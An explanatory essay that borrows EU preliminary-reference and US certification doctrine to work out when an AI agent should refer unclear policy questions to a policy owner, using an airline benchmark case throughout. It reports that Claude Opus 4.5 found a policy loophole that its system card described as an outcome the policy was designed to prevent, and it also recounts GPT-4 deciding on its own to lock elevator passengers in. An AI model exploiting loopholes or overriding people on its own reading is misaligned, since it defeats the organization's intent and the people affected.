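# When an AI agent should ask the policy owner for a ruling: lessons from the acte clair doctrine and certified questions

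## What a referral is, and the court procedures it is modelled on

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can take actions such as changing a booking or deleting a file. Organizations usually give their agents written policies, and eventually a case comes up that the text does not settle. The agent can then choose an interpretation and act on it, or it can send the question to whoever in the organization has authority over the policy (a referral) and act on the answer.

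Courts have long faced the same choice, because they often apply law on which another court has the final say. An Italian judge applying EU law can ask the EU Court of Justice what a rule means, under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). This is called a preliminary reference. A US federal judge applying New York law can put a question to New York's highest court, a procedure called certification. Both procedures have decades of rules and disputes about when a judge should ask, far more than anyone has yet worked out for AI agents.

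Better drafting would reduce the number of unsettled cases but not eliminate them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which uses the law on people who act for others to analyze AI agents, argues that an agent's orders, and the powers that come with them, can nearly always be read in more than one way. In its example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform but doesn't indicate which customers it may target or how it may market to them. Some vagueness is also deliberate. The University of Utah's *University Rule 1-001* (2009), which governs how the university writes its regulations, says drafters should keep policies general so that they don't need constant revision.

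### The airline example

The example used throughout comes from τ²-bench, a test built by the company Sierra in which an agent acts as an airline's customer-service worker and serves simulated customers. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. It also lets passengers on all reservations, including basic economy, change cabin "without changing the flights", and it allows flight changes on more expensive tickets. A customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move their flight to two days later. May the customer pay to upgrade to economy and then change the flight?

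Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, concluded that the customer may. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model began from the ban, noticed the cabin rule, combined the two and called the result "a legitimate path within the policy". The benchmark's graders had expected a refusal, so the answer counted as a failure. Anthropic described the solution as insightful and legitimate in the announcement, but in the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) it classed the same behaviour as a loophole and described the result as "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent".

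The wording does support both readings. After the upgrade, the customer no longer holds a basic economy ticket and has paid the difference in price. But the policy allows a cabin change only "without changing the flights", and the customer is upgrading in order to change the flight. The unsettled question is whether the ban depends on the ticket the customer first bought or the cabin the customer holds when asking for the change. However long an agent reasons about this, it can only guess, because the answer depends on what the airline wants the rule to do. When Anthropic explicitly stated in the policy that the aim was to prevent any path to modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. At a real airline, a sentence or two from someone with authority over the policy would have had the same effect.

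Sierra has since incorporated a broad set of community corrections into the airline tasks. The original wording is more useful here because it does not settle the question.

### Policy, policy owner, ruling and referral

A policy is a written directive that an organization issues to govern what people, or software, may do on its behalf. UC San Diego's *Policy Toolkit (Beta Test)* describes a policy as a governing principle that mandates or constrains actions, and contrasts it with a guideline, which is optional. The airline's rules on tickets are policy in this sense.

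The policy owner is the person or body with authority to say what an organization's policy means. Under the University of Utah's rule, the owner "may respond to questions about, and provide interpretation of the Policy". UC San Diego also makes its owners responsible for interpretation, and Wentworth Institute of Technology's *Development, Management, and Approval of Policies* assigns it to a "Responsible Officer". Northern Arizona University's *Policy on Policies (Interim)* (2026) defines the owner as the senior executive who creates, implements and oversees a policy, but the definition doesn't mention interpretation. An agent working there would know whom to ask but not whether the answer settled the question.

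A ruling is the policy owner's authoritative answer to a referred question. A helpful email from the right office may not qualify, because it may bind no one. At the University of Utah, the president, vice presidents and their delegates can issue Rules that interpret policies where these are "silent, vague or flexible". A Rule binds all faculty, staff and students unless its text provides otherwise, but the university does not give a policy owner's interpretation that force. An organization that wants its agents to refer questions has to decide whether they will get back a binding answer or a non-binding interpretation.

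A referral sends a question about a policy's meaning to the policy owner, but the agent still decides the case. Human staff already work under similar procedures. At Oregon State University (2018), an employee who is unsure how a fiscal policy applies writes to a contact in the local business center and explains what they are trying to do. If doubt remains, the center's manager may recommend going to the policy's steward, who gives further guidance. When an interpretation has gone beyond the business center, the Fiscal Policy Officer records the answer as a frequently asked question or a formal "decision" and posts it on the program's website, where the next employee can look it up.

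Lawyers distinguish interpretation, which settles what a rule means in general, from application, which decides whether particular facts fall under it. Oregon State's procedure combines the two. In a referral, the policy owner interprets the rule and the agent applies it. In the airline example, the policy owner would rule on whether the ban covers an upgraded ticket. The agent would still have to check this customer's booking, find a seat and work out the fare.

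### Other questions an agent can ask

The same customer could prompt several questions that look like referrals. The agent might ask whether the customer would pay for an upgrade. The question is sensible, and only the customer can answer it, but the answer can't change what the airline's policy means.

The agent might instead hand the whole conversation to a human colleague. Customer-service benchmarks of this kind give the agent a tool for doing so when a request is beyond its powers, but no way to ask the policy's author a question and then continue with the case. So the agent must either decide the point alone or hand over the whole case, including the parts it could handle well.

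Requests for permission are the hardest to distinguish from referrals, since the agent sends both up the hierarchy and may get a yes to either. Suppose a supervisor agrees that the agent may upgrade and move this one booking. The supervisor may believe that the policy allows it, or may be making an exception for a customer with a death in the family. Either way, the next agent faces the same doubt. At the University of Utah, a "Policy Officer" can allow exceptions and the policy owner interprets the policy. For Rule 1-001 itself, though, the Vice President and General Counsel holds both roles. The question the agent asks therefore determines whether a request is a referral, regardless of who receives it.

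Researchers who measure agents' questions have trouble drawing similar distinctions. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents ask before acting, includes a study in which a model receives a standing policy and a task and can either act or ask. If it asks, it receives an approval, a denial or an approval with changes, and a checker then compares its actions with the policy. The study also tries to distinguish requests for permission from requests for a missing fact. This failed in one group of cases, because all 51 responses scored as requests for permission alone also named the missing fact in the permission question. Accuracy in that group could be anywhere from 29.6% to 100%, so the study gives no single figure. Referrals would add another category, and an agent that asks "May I upgrade this customer and then move the flight?" could mean any of several things.

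### How a preliminary reference runs

Any national court with a case before it may ask the Court of Justice what EU law means, if it considers that it needs the answer to give judgment. A court of last instance, whose decision in the case nobody can appeal, must ask, subject to some exceptions. One exception, *acte clair*, applies when the meaning of the EU provision is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt.

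A dispute between two Italian cleaning firms and a railway company shows the steps of a referral. *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 15 April 2021* (Bobek, 2021) recounts the case. An Advocate General advises the Court of Justice in a public opinion before the judges rule. In 2006 the firms won a contract to clean railway stations and other premises around Cagliari. When their costs rose, they asked the railway company for a higher price, and it refused. The firms sued, lost and appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. In November 2016 the Council asked the Court of Justice whether EU law permits national rules that exclude price review in such contracts.

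The answer came in April 2018, almost seventeen months later. The Court held that the EU directive on these contracts did not prohibit national rules without periodic price review. It refused to consider some of the treaty articles the Council had listed, because the Council had not explained why they mattered to the dispute. It left the Council of State to determine the facts, interpret Italian law and decide whether the firms should get their money.

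The asking court also controls the referral. As Bobek explains, the parties can argue for a reference but cannot force one, and the court can refer without their prompting and chooses when to do so. It can even ask again in the same case, for instance if it has trouble understanding the first answer or a new question of law comes up. In October 2018 the cleaning firms pressed the Council of State to refer further questions, and it went back to the Court of Justice to ask whether it had to send them.

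The Court's answer binds the court that asked. Any court of last instance that later faces the same question may rely on that ruling instead of asking again, an exception known as *acte éclairé*. If a court refers the question anyway, the Court can reply with a short reasoned order.

### How certification runs

Certification grew out of a problem that the US Supreme Court created in 1938, when it held in *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* that federal courts must apply the law of the state in which they sit, except in matters of federal law. The Court gave no guidance on what to do when state law is unclear. *Interactive Judicial Federalism* (Kaye and Weissman, 2000), co-written by Judith Kaye while she was New York's Chief Judge, describes how federal judges had to predict how the state's highest court would rule, which one court called "informed prophecy". In a 1960 case, Judge Henry Friendly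 had to predict how New York's courts would expect California's courts to rule on a point that neither had considered.

Many of the predictions turned out wrong. Nobody can appeal from a federal court to a state's highest court, so the one court with authority over the question could not correct the mistake in that case and could only disagree in a later one. An AI agent that guesses at what a policy means is in much the same position as the federal court, unless the organization has arranged for the policy owner to see the agent's decision.

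One older remedy was abstention, in which the federal court paused the case and sent the parties to get an answer from the state courts, usually through a separate suit. Certification spares them the second suit, because the federal court puts its question directly to the state's highest court. New York adopted the procedure in 1986 and opened it to the US Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the highest courts of other states, but not to federal trial courts. By 2000, Kaye and Weissman counted forty-five state high courts that could accept certified questions, though only two federal appeals courts had ever sent one to New York.

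The division of labour resembles the European one. The state court gives a definitive statement of state law, and the federal court keeps the case and decides it accordingly. But certification has no counterpart to the European duty to refer. A federal court weighs several factors in deciding whether to certify, and the state court can decline the question.

### How far the comparison holds

Neither Bobek nor Kaye and Weissman discuss AI. Matching their courts to an organization and its agent is an inference, and it runs like this:

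| In the courts | In an organization | In the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| National or federal court with the case | Agent | Customer-service agent |
| Court of Justice or state high court | Policy owner | Whoever at the airline has authority over the ticket rules |
| Litigant | Customer or employee | Passenger with a basic economy ticket |
| Statute or treaty | Policy | Rules on flight changes and cabin changes |

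The second row is the weakest. The Court of Justice had nothing to gain from either answer about station cleaning, and it took written observations from both the firms and the railway company, as well as from the Italian government and the European Commission. The airline's policy owner works for the airline, which earns money from upgrades and from customers who give up and buy a new ticket. The passenger takes no part in the exchange. A ruling can therefore settle how the agent should act for the airline, but not what the airline owes the passenger under the contract or consumer law. Policy owners also tend to write the policies they interpret, as they do at UC San Diego, so an owner can change a rule while claiming to explain it. Oregon State University has a separate form for proposing a new or revised policy, which seems a sensible practice to copy.

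The agent also lacks a judge's independence. A national court alone decides whether it needs a ruling, and nobody in the case can give it orders. The airline, however, can instruct its agent to refer every question about ticket rules, or none, and can read every transcript afterwards. This makes a duty to refer easier to enforce. Bobek counts enforcement of the courts' duty among the sleeping dogs of EU law, which everyone thinks it best to leave undisturbed, but an airline has no reason to avoid enforcing such a duty on its own software.

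A judge who misreads a directive gets one case wrong, or a handful, but an airline may run thousands of conversations on copies of a single model, and the copies are likely to share its mistakes. Anthropic saw the loophole behaviour persist across several saved versions of Claude Opus 4.5, even though the model had not been told to look for loopholes. A misreading of that kind could affect thousands of bookings before anyone at the airline noticed. Asking is also more useful at this scale, since one ruling can govern all of those bookings.

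### Proposals for AI so far

Published proposals to give AI agents a referral procedure based on either court model are hard to find, though some may exist. The closest work is by He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that legal systems limit ambiguity through institutions such as appellate review, and that the methods for training AI on written principles have nothing similar. In one example, they had GPT-4 run an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Earlier passengers had mentioned a strict lockdown against a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model decided on its own that the First Law's ban on harm required locking them in for their safety, and it released them only after it was told in a further prompt that time had passed.

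He and colleagues propose two remedies. One revises ambiguous rules until interpreters disagree less about them, much as a government agency issues regulations to clarify a statute. The other prescribes a method of reading the rules, as the traditional canons of interpretation do for judges. In tests on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, each remedy made a panel of model interpreters more consistent. Both are useful before a case arrives, but neither gives an agent someone to ask when it is in doubt during a case.

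*QuadSentinel* (2025), a system for enforcing safety policies on groups of agents, brings in a human after the agent has acted. In one worked scenario, the policy forbids deleting "critical system files" without defining "critical". An agent tries to delete a log file from a temporary folder. One component wrongly flags the file as critical, another overrules it, and the deletion goes ahead. Later a human expert reads the record and replaces the vague test with a precise one, based on which folders a file is in, and the system applies that test from then on. The expert's decision is close to a ruling. Waiting for it did no harm because the file was a disposable log, but an important file would have been deleted before the expert answered.

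## Deciding which agents must refer and which questions qualify

Under Article 267, a lower court "may" request a ruling, while a court of last instance "shall". In *HP Bulmer Ltd and Another v J Bollinger Sa and others* (1974), Lord Justice Stephenson of the English Court of Appeal described this as the difference between a power and an obligation. An organization needs a similar division between agents that may refer a question and agents that must, because a duty to refer every doubt would overwhelm the policy owner. Applying the courts' rules to agents is an inference.

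### Why only courts of last instance must refer

The duty to refer is meant to stop any member state from building up a body of case-law that conflicts with EU law. The Court of Justice gave this reason in *Hoffmann-La Roche AG v. Centrafarm Vertriebsgesellschaft Pharmazeutischer Erzeugnisse mbH* (1977) and repeated it in *Case C-767/23 [Remling]* (2026).

The dispute over station cleaning shows why the duty falls on the highest courts. If the regional court in Sardinia misread the EU directive, the Council of State could correct it on appeal, but no Italian court could correct the Council of State. Because supreme courts are responsible for keeping national law consistent, a mistake there could become the rule for the whole country.

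Bobek distinguishes two purposes of the procedure. Referrals help a judge decide the case at hand, which is why any court may make one. The rulings also build up into precedents that keep EU law uniform, and the duty to refer serves this second purpose. The Court of Justice has also justified the duty on the ground that a court of last instance is an individual's final chance to assert a right under EU law. For agents, these two justifications for the duty can lead to different conclusions about when it should apply.

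### What "last instance" could mean for an agent

National law fixes a court's place in the system of appeals, but an organization must define an agent's place itself. For an agent, "last instance" could mean that no human reviews its decision, that the person affected cannot appeal, or that its act is irreversible.

Human review bears most directly on the concern in *Hoffmann-La Roche*, because regular checks on how the agent reads the policy make a misreading less likely to become established practice. The checks need not cover every case. Suppose airline staff read 2% of transcripts, and the agent has wrongly let 500 customers upgrade and then change their flights. Staff should see about ten of those conversations, which is probably enough for someone to notice a pattern.

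Review only works if the reviewer can see how the agent read the policy. A record that shows only a paid upgrade and a new travel date looks like an ordinary sale. The reviewer may also have no more authority over the policy than the agent has. In the courts, the duty to refer then falls on the higher court. The Council of State, for example, had to refer a question that the Sardinian court could choose whether to refer. By the same reasoning, a supervisor with the final say over the agent's decisions would have to refer the question to the policy owner.

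The formal test for whether a court must refer is whether national law offers a remedy against its decision. This works because someone usually loses a lawsuit and has a reason to appeal. A customer-service agent's errors are less likely to be challenged when they favor the customer. A passenger who is wrongly refused a flight change can complain or ask for a human, but if the agent wrongly allows the change, the passenger is satisfied and the airline may never find out. So on the same question, the agent can be deciding at last instance when it allows the change but not when it refuses.

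The argument about a person's final chance to assert a right applies better to irreversible acts than *Hoffmann-La Roche* does. One wrongly deleted file doesn't establish a practice, so that case gives little reason to make the agent refer. Later review is also less useful for these acts, since a supervisor who reads the record after the deletion can prevent the next mistake but can't restore the file. A flight change is somewhere in between, because the airline can usually move the passenger back, but only until it sells the old seat to someone else.

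A workable test is whether anyone with authority to correct the agent's reading of the policy will see the decision in time to do so. If nobody will, the agent decides at last instance. An agent that drafts decisions for such a person to approve may ask the policy owner for a ruling but need not. An agent that changes bookings on its own, with customer complaints as the only check, must ask before it allows a doubtful change.

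The organization should apply this test to each type of action in advance and tell the agent the result. Unlike a judge, who knows whether the parties can appeal, an agent usually can't tell whether anyone reads its transcripts. If it wrongly assumes someone does, it will treat a required referral as optional.

### When the agent thinks a policy is void

For some questions, an agent's place in the hierarchy should make no difference. In *Foto-Frost v Hauptzollamt Lübeck-Ost* (1987), the Court of Justice ruled that a lower court cannot decide for itself that an EU act is invalid. The text of Article 267 apparently allowed lower courts to do so, since it treats questions about an act's validity and questions about its meaning alike.

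Foto-Frost, a German company, imported binoculars made in East Germany that it had bought from traders in Denmark and the United Kingdom. Customs offices let them in free of duty, but a later check found that the company owed duty. The principal customs office thought it should not collect the money, because Foto-Frost could not have been expected to spot the officials' mistake. The sum, about 64,000 German marks, was too large for the office to waive without the European Commission's approval, which the Commission refused. The Finance Court in Hamburg doubted that the Commission's decision was valid and asked whether it could declare the decision invalid itself.

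The Court of Justice held that a national court may reject arguments against an EU act and treat the act as valid, but may not declare it invalid. Disagreement between courts over an act's validity would threaten the unity of EU law, and the Treaty already gave the Court of Justice exclusive power to annul such acts in direct actions. The Court was also better placed to decide because the institution that adopted the act could appear there to defend it.

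The Court then found the Commission's decision invalid. The Hamburg judges had been right to doubt it, but they still had no power to act on their doubts alone. Similarly, being accurate or confident would not give an agent the power to act alone.

The opposite rule had serious arguments in its favor. Advocate General Mancini, who advised the Court of Justice in *Foto-Frost*, counted at least ten national judgments that had accepted it or given it practical effect. Its supporters relied on the wording of the article and warned that references would flood the Court. They also argued that one court's finding of invalidity affects only the case before it, and that the losing side can appeal. Both points are much weaker for an agent, because every copy of the model might disregard the policy, and the customers who benefited would not complain.

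The exceptions that can excuse a court from referring a question of interpretation do not apply to questions of validity. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer delivered on 30 June 2005* considered whether the *Foto-Frost* duty to refer validity questions was absolute. Bobek treats it as settled that the duty has no exceptions. This rules out what the English High Court did in 1985, before *Foto-Frost*. The High Court accepted that only the Court of Justice could rule on validity, but struck down a provision anyway because the Court of Justice had recently found a similarly worded one invalid.

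Suppose a passenger tells the airline's agent that the ban on changing basic economy flights breaks consumer law. Following *Foto-Frost*, the agent may consider the argument, find it unconvincing and apply the ban. If the agent finds the argument convincing, it must refer the question to the policy owner. It must also refer if it notices on its own that the ban contradicts a more senior policy, or that nobody with the necessary authority approved it. Passengers have an obvious motive to make such arguments, so it helps that the agent cannot accept them on its own.

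The policy owner often wrote the policy, so they may be the wrong person to ask whether it is valid. In *Foto-Frost*, the Commission had made the decision in dispute, and a separate body, the Court of Justice, ruled on its validity. An organization could send questions about a policy's validity to its legal department, or to whoever approves policies, and let the owner defend the policy there.

The agent need not act while it waits for a ruling. The Hamburg court had suspended the customs demand before it referred, and the Court of Justice left open whether national courts might need more freedom to rule on validity when deciding on interim measures. An agent can similarly refrain from an action it thinks unlawful without declaring the policy void.

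### When the agent wants to use an exception

Courts also face a stricter duty to refer when they want to use an exceptional power. The leading case is *Association France Nature Environnement v Premier ministre* (2016), in which an environmental association challenged a French decree on the environmental assessment of public plans. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, found parts of the decree unlawful, partly because it let the same authority draw up a plan and give the environmental opinion on it without ensuring that the advisers were independent. But annulling those parts retroactively could have cast doubt on many plans adopted under them, and the gap in the law might have harmed the environment, so the court wanted to keep them in effect until 1 January 2016.

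Normally only the Court of Justice can let national rules that conflict with EU law stay in force temporarily. In 2012 it allowed a national court to do so to protect the environment, under four conditions. The measure had to implement EU environmental law correctly in other respects. Annulling it had to leave a gap that would do more damage to the environment, and new legislation had to be unable to prevent that damage. The measure could stay in effect only as long as strictly necessary to correct the fault.

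The Conseil d'État asked whether it had to refer every time it wanted to use this power. The Court of Justice answered that a court of last instance must refer if it has "the slightest doubt" about how to interpret or apply EU law here. It may decline to refer only if it is convinced that there is no reasonable doubt and shows why in detail. The Court noted that the power was exceptional and that it had not ruled on the matter since 2012. Misuse could also undermine the primacy of EU law over national law.

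The counterpart is an agent whose policy lets it waive a rule. Suppose the airline's policy allows agents to waive the ban on flight changes "in cases of exceptional hardship", and a passenger asks for a waiver because a close friend has died. The agent already has the power to grant one, but it needs to know whether the policy counts a friend's death as exceptional hardship. If it has even a slight doubt, it should refer the question, because a loose reading of "hardship" could gradually make the ban meaningless.

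The duty to refer could loosen as rulings build up. The Court was strict partly because there were few earlier rulings, and an airline whose policy owner had explained in twenty rulings what counts as hardship would have less need to be strict.

It is debatable whether the upgrade in the main example falls under this stricter duty. The rule on cabin changes is an ordinary permission that the policy does not present as an exception, but it would let the passenger do what another clause forbids. An airline could extend the stricter duty to every reading with that effect, but this would probably catch many routine requests, since fare rules are full of permissions that limit prohibitions. It seems better to reserve the stricter duty for powers that the policy itself describes as exceptional, and to screen the upgrade question in the ordinary way.

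### Would any answer change the outcome?

In *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (1982), the Court of Justice held that a court of last instance need not refer a question if it is irrelevant, an earlier ruling has answered it, or the answer is obvious. A court must check for these exceptions even when it is busy. In *Remling*, the Dutch court had given 11,047 judgments on immigration cases in four years, and the Court of Justice still held that a court of last instance cannot reject an argument based on EU law without first considering whether it must refer.

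A question is irrelevant if the answer, whatever it is, "can in no way affect the outcome of the case". Bobek accepts that this may not be a real exception, since the Court of Justice would refuse an irrelevant question from any court. In the cleaning dispute, for example, the Council of State had also asked whether the EU directive was valid if the directive itself ruled out price review. The Court found that the directive left price review to national rules, so it treated the validity question as hypothetical.

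An agent can check whether a question is relevant by working out what it would do under each plausible answer. In the airline example, if the ban depends on the ticket the passenger first bought, the agent refuses the change. If it depends on the cabin the passenger is booked in when asking, the agent sells the upgrade and moves the passenger to the later flight. The answer matters as long as the later flight has a free seat and the passenger is willing to pay the difference in fare. If that flight is full, the passenger can't travel on it under either reading.

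The agent should therefore search for seats and quote the price before it refers a question to the policy owner. Courts may choose when to refer, but Bobek notes that the Court of Justice welcomes references from judges who have waited until the dispute has fully taken shape. An airline's agent may reach that point in only a few minutes.

The court hearing a case judges whether a question is relevant to it. In *Tedeschi v Denkavit Commerciale SRL* (1977), the Court of Justice held that it could not criticize a national court's reasons for referring and would assume that the court needed the answer. The Court has since become somewhat less deferential, and it declined to interpret treaty articles whose relevance the Council of State had not explained. A policy owner could reasonably rely on the agent's judgment of relevance too, as long as the agent says what it would do under each answer.

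### Has the policy owner already answered?

The exception for earlier rulings, *acte éclairé*, goes back to *Da Costa en Schaake NV and Others/Nederlandse Belastingadministratie* (1963), where the Court of Justice held that the duty to refer can lose its purpose when the Court has already answered a materially identical question in a similar case. In *CILFIT*, the Court went further and held that an earlier decision on the same point of law can be enough, even if the questions were "not strictly identical" and the decision came from a different kind of proceeding. Bobek adds that a single precedent may be enough if the Court stated its position clearly.

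An agent should search past rulings for the point in doubt as well as for matching facts. Suppose another passenger once upgraded from basic economy to business class and then asked to cancel, and the policy owner ruled that all basic economy restrictions depend on the cabin a passenger holds when making the request. That ruling also covers flight changes, so the agent can allow the current passenger's flight change without asking again. If the owner had ruled only that cancellation *fees* depend on the current cabin, the agent would have to stretch that reasoning to cover an outright ban, a question the owner had not answered.

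A ruling that the policy owner gave to a human employee, or published for all staff, should count as much as one given to an agent. A supervisor's decision to let one passenger change flights doesn't count as a ruling, since it may only have been a favour. The agent also has to check that the airline hasn't rewritten the clause since the ruling.

A court may have to refer a question even when an earlier ruling exists. Bobek describes a duty to refer when a court of last instance wants to depart from what the Court of Justice has held, or finds that the Court's own decisions conflict. The Court's 2021 judgment in the cleaning case added another ground, difficulty in understanding the scope of an earlier judgment. Millet (2022), in *Cilfit Still Fits*, suggests that the judges had in mind national courts that had disregarded preliminary rulings, in particular Germany's Federal Constitutional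 Court. An agent that finds two conflicting rulings should likewise send both to the policy owner, because if it picked one, another agent might pick the other.

### Is this interpretation or only application?

National courts are supposed to apply the rules themselves, but they have often asked the Court of Justice to do that too. Bobek's best examples come from air travel. Under EU law, an airline does not have to compensate passengers for a cancelled flight if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the cancellation. The Court defined these early on as events that are not inherent in an airline's normal activity and are beyond its actual control.

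National courts kept asking the Court whether the definition covered particular events: a collision with a bird, the closure of airspace after a volcano erupted in Iceland, an unruly passenger whose behaviour led the pilot to divert the flight, and a tyre damaged by debris on the runway. Bobek doubts that these were questions of interpretation, because the Court had already said what the rule meant. He thinks that if a deer or a naked man ran onto the runway next, a national court should simply apply the definition.

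The Court faced similar questions in other fields. In motor insurance, it had to decide whether the "use of vehicles" includes opening a car door and scraping the next car, and in employment law, whether a firefighter was working while on call at home and required to reach work within eight minutes. Bobek agrees with an earlier Advocate General, Francis Jacobs, that detailed answers to very specific questions may only provoke more questions.

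Bobek admits that there is no clear border between interpretation and application, and his example of an unruly airline passenger shows why. The Court held that such behaviour can count as an extraordinary circumstance unless the airline contributed to it or ignored warning signs. That condition applies to every later case of an unruly passenger, so a question about particular facts added to the rule. Bobek answers that a court is asking for interpretation when it wants the Court to narrow, broaden, qualify or depart from an existing definition, and should say so. But a judge may not realize that a definition needs qualifying until someone tries to apply it.

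His practical test is more useful. The judge should ask, "is the question I am now facing likely to arise again", in the same court or before colleagues in other member states. The question need not be legally important. The test makes the judge state the question in general terms and filters out cases so unusual that a ruling would help nobody else.

The test has only limited support in the law. The Court of Justice did not adopt Bobek's proposal as a whole, but Millet, who worked on the draft of Bobek's opinion, points to a smaller change in the 2021 judgment. The Court restated the exception for obvious answers to require that the correct *interpretation* of EU law be obvious, where *CILFIT* had referred to its correct *application*. Other parts of the judgment kept the old wording, and Millet thinks the Court still has to prove the change is real by giving fewer answers tailored to the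 facts. The Court used the new wording again in *Remling*.

Bobek's test is easier for an organization to apply than for a judge, who has to guess how often a question will come up elsewhere. An airline, for example, can search its transcripts to find out. The test will also filter out fewer questions, because an agent that handles thousands of conversations will meet the same odd question more often than a single court would.

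In the airline example, the agent should ask about the rule, not this passenger's booking. It should ask whether the ban depends on the original ticket or the current cabin, which is a question of interpretation that will arise again whenever a passenger tries upgrading first.

Suppose the policy owner rules that the ban still covers anyone who upgrades in order to change flights. The next passenger upgraded a week ago, says it was for the legroom, and now wants to travel a day later. The passenger's reason for upgrading is a question of fact, which the agent has to judge from the booking history and the conversation. If such cases keep coming up, the agent can go back to the owner for interpretation and ask for a more precise rule, such as a minimum time between an upgrade and a flight change.

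An agent has no duty to refer a question that is too specific or too rare to pass the screening, but it may still ask. Bobek states that a court of last instance keeps the same option to refer as any other court. This option is most valuable before an irreversible act, when even a question that will never come up again may be worth asking.

The upgrade question passes all three checks if the later flight has a seat, the passenger will pay and no ruling covers the point. An agent deciding at last instance would then have to refer it, unless the policy's meaning was already obvious.

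## Judging whether the policy is clear enough to apply without asking

A question that passes those checks still needs no referral if the policy's meaning is obvious. This exception, *acte clair*, is the most contested of the three in *CILFIT*. An agent can easily get it wrong, because a misreading may seem obvious to whoever made it. None of the judges and commentators below discusses AI, so applying their arguments to agents is an inference.

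### The wool importers

Bobek recounts the dispute over wool that the exception comes from. Italy's Ministry of Health charged a levy for health inspections of wool imported from outside the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. The importers relied on a Community regulation that stopped member states from imposing charges equivalent to customs duties on certain animal products. The Ministry answered that the regulation didn't cover wool.

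When the case reached Italy's Court of Cassation, a court of last instance, the two sides also disagreed about whether it had to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Ministry said the regulation's meaning was too obvious to require a referral. The importers said a supreme court had to refer once a party had raised a question about the regulation. The Court of Cassation asked the Court of Justice whether the duty to refer was automatic or depended on a reasonable doubt.

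The Court of Justice largely adopted the Ministry's argument. In 1982, it held that a court of last instance need not refer a question to it if the correct application of the law is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. The Court itself added the word "reasonable".

Even with this exception available, the Court of Cassation made a second reference to ask the question about wool that the Ministry had called too obvious to refer. Mancini (1984), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Mancini*, told the Court of Justice that it would have to determine whether wool fell within the regulation, and the court settled the question later that month in *CILFIT v Ministero della Sanita* (1984).

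### What a court has to be convinced of

Under *CILFIT*, a judge who is sure of the answer must also be convinced that judges in other countries and the Court of Justice would find it equally plain before deciding without a referral. The Court of Justice said the purpose of the duty to refer is to prevent divergence between courts, which one judge's certainty can't do.

The judgment lists several reasons why a judge might wrongly expect others to agree. EU legislation exists in many languages, all equally authentic, so interpreting a provision involves comparing the versions. *The Multilingualism Paradox* (Van der Jeught, 2025) points out that people can look up their rights in their own language but cannot rely on that version alone. A familiar legal term may also have a different meaning in EU law than in the judge's national law. Finally, the judge must read the provision in light of EU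 law as a whole, its objectives and its state of development on the date when the provision applies.

Lawyers have long argued over whether courts must complete every item on this list or may choose which ones to use. Bobek thinks neither reading works, because no court could complete every item, and if courts may choose, nobody can enforce the duty to refer without deciding arbitrarily which courts broke it.

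### What the Court kept and changed in 2021

In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), its second judgment in the station-cleaning dispute, the Court of Justice had a good opportunity to replace the test but kept all three exceptions. A court of last instance must still be convinced that other courts would find the answer equally obvious, but the judgment changed how it becomes convinced.

The 2021 judgment narrowed the "others" from the courts of other member states in general, as in *CILFIT*, to the other courts of last instance and the Court of Justice. Millet infers that doubts among lower courts in other countries no longer matter. He finds it more debatable whether a supreme court may ignore doubts among the lower courts of its own country.

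Judges also no longer need to worry that they must read a directive in every official language. They must consider the differences between versions that they know about, particularly those that a party has pointed out and someone has verified. Koutrakos (2021), in *Preliminary references and the right of courts of last resort*, calls this guidance pragmatic. Millet assumes that checking one or two foreign versions is enough. He adds that a provision isn't clear merely because all the versions match, since its meaning also depends on context and purpose.

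The most important change for an agent is that, under the judgment, a provision can be open to several interpretations and still be clear, as long as the alternatives do not seem "sufficiently plausible" to the court hearing the case. The Court of Justice left out this qualification when it summarized the judgment in its monthly digest, which makes the rule look looser than it is. The digest does keep the warning that a court must be "particularly vigilant" before finding no reasonable doubt if it learns of diverging case-law, at home or abroad.

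In *Remling* (2026), the Court of Justice added that a court must say why it thinks the answer would be equally obvious to the others, though it need not prove in detail that they would agree.

Commentators disagree about how much the Court changed the test. Morten Broberg and Niels Fenger think it overhauled the test and relaxed it significantly. Millet, who cites them, sees minor clarifications, most of which raise new questions of interpretation and leave the outcome about as hard to predict as before.

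### When other judges already disagree

If the test is whether other judges would find the answer obvious, open disagreement among them should count heavily against calling it obvious. Bobek shows that the Court of Justice has not consistently treated disagreement this way.

*Intermodal Transports* (2005) concerned the classification of a product in the EU's customs tariff. One party relied on a decision by another member state's customs authority, which had classified similar goods for someone else. The national court thought the authority had misread the tariff. The Court of Justice said the national court could still call its own reading obvious, provided it took "particular care".

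In *X and van Dijk* (2015), the disagreement was between courts in the same country. A lower Dutch court had already referred a question to the Court of Justice when the same question came before the Hoge Raad, the Dutch supreme court. The Hoge Raad asked whether it could decide its own case without referring the question or waiting for the answer. The Court of Justice held that it could, because only the supreme court could judge whether its case involved an *acte clair*, and a lower court's doubts did not prevent it from finding one.

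The Court decided *Ferreira da Silva e Brito* on the same day. The applicants sued the Portuguese state for damages over its supreme court's interpretation of "transfer of a business", a term in an EU directive. They argued that the supreme court should have referred the question because the lower courts in the case had contradicted each other. The Court of Justice repeated that contradictory decisions do not in themselves create a duty to refer. It then held that the Portuguese court had that duty because national case-law conflicted and the term had often caused difficulty in other member states.

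In each 2015 case, judges within one country disagreed about a provision of EU law, but only the Portuguese court had to refer. The best distinction Bobek can find is that the term in the Portuguese case had also confused courts elsewhere in the Union. On that view, a supreme court may settle a disagreement among its own country's courts and must refer only when courts across the Union diverge. He sees no logic in this, because the duty to refer exists to prevent deviant case-law in *any* member state.

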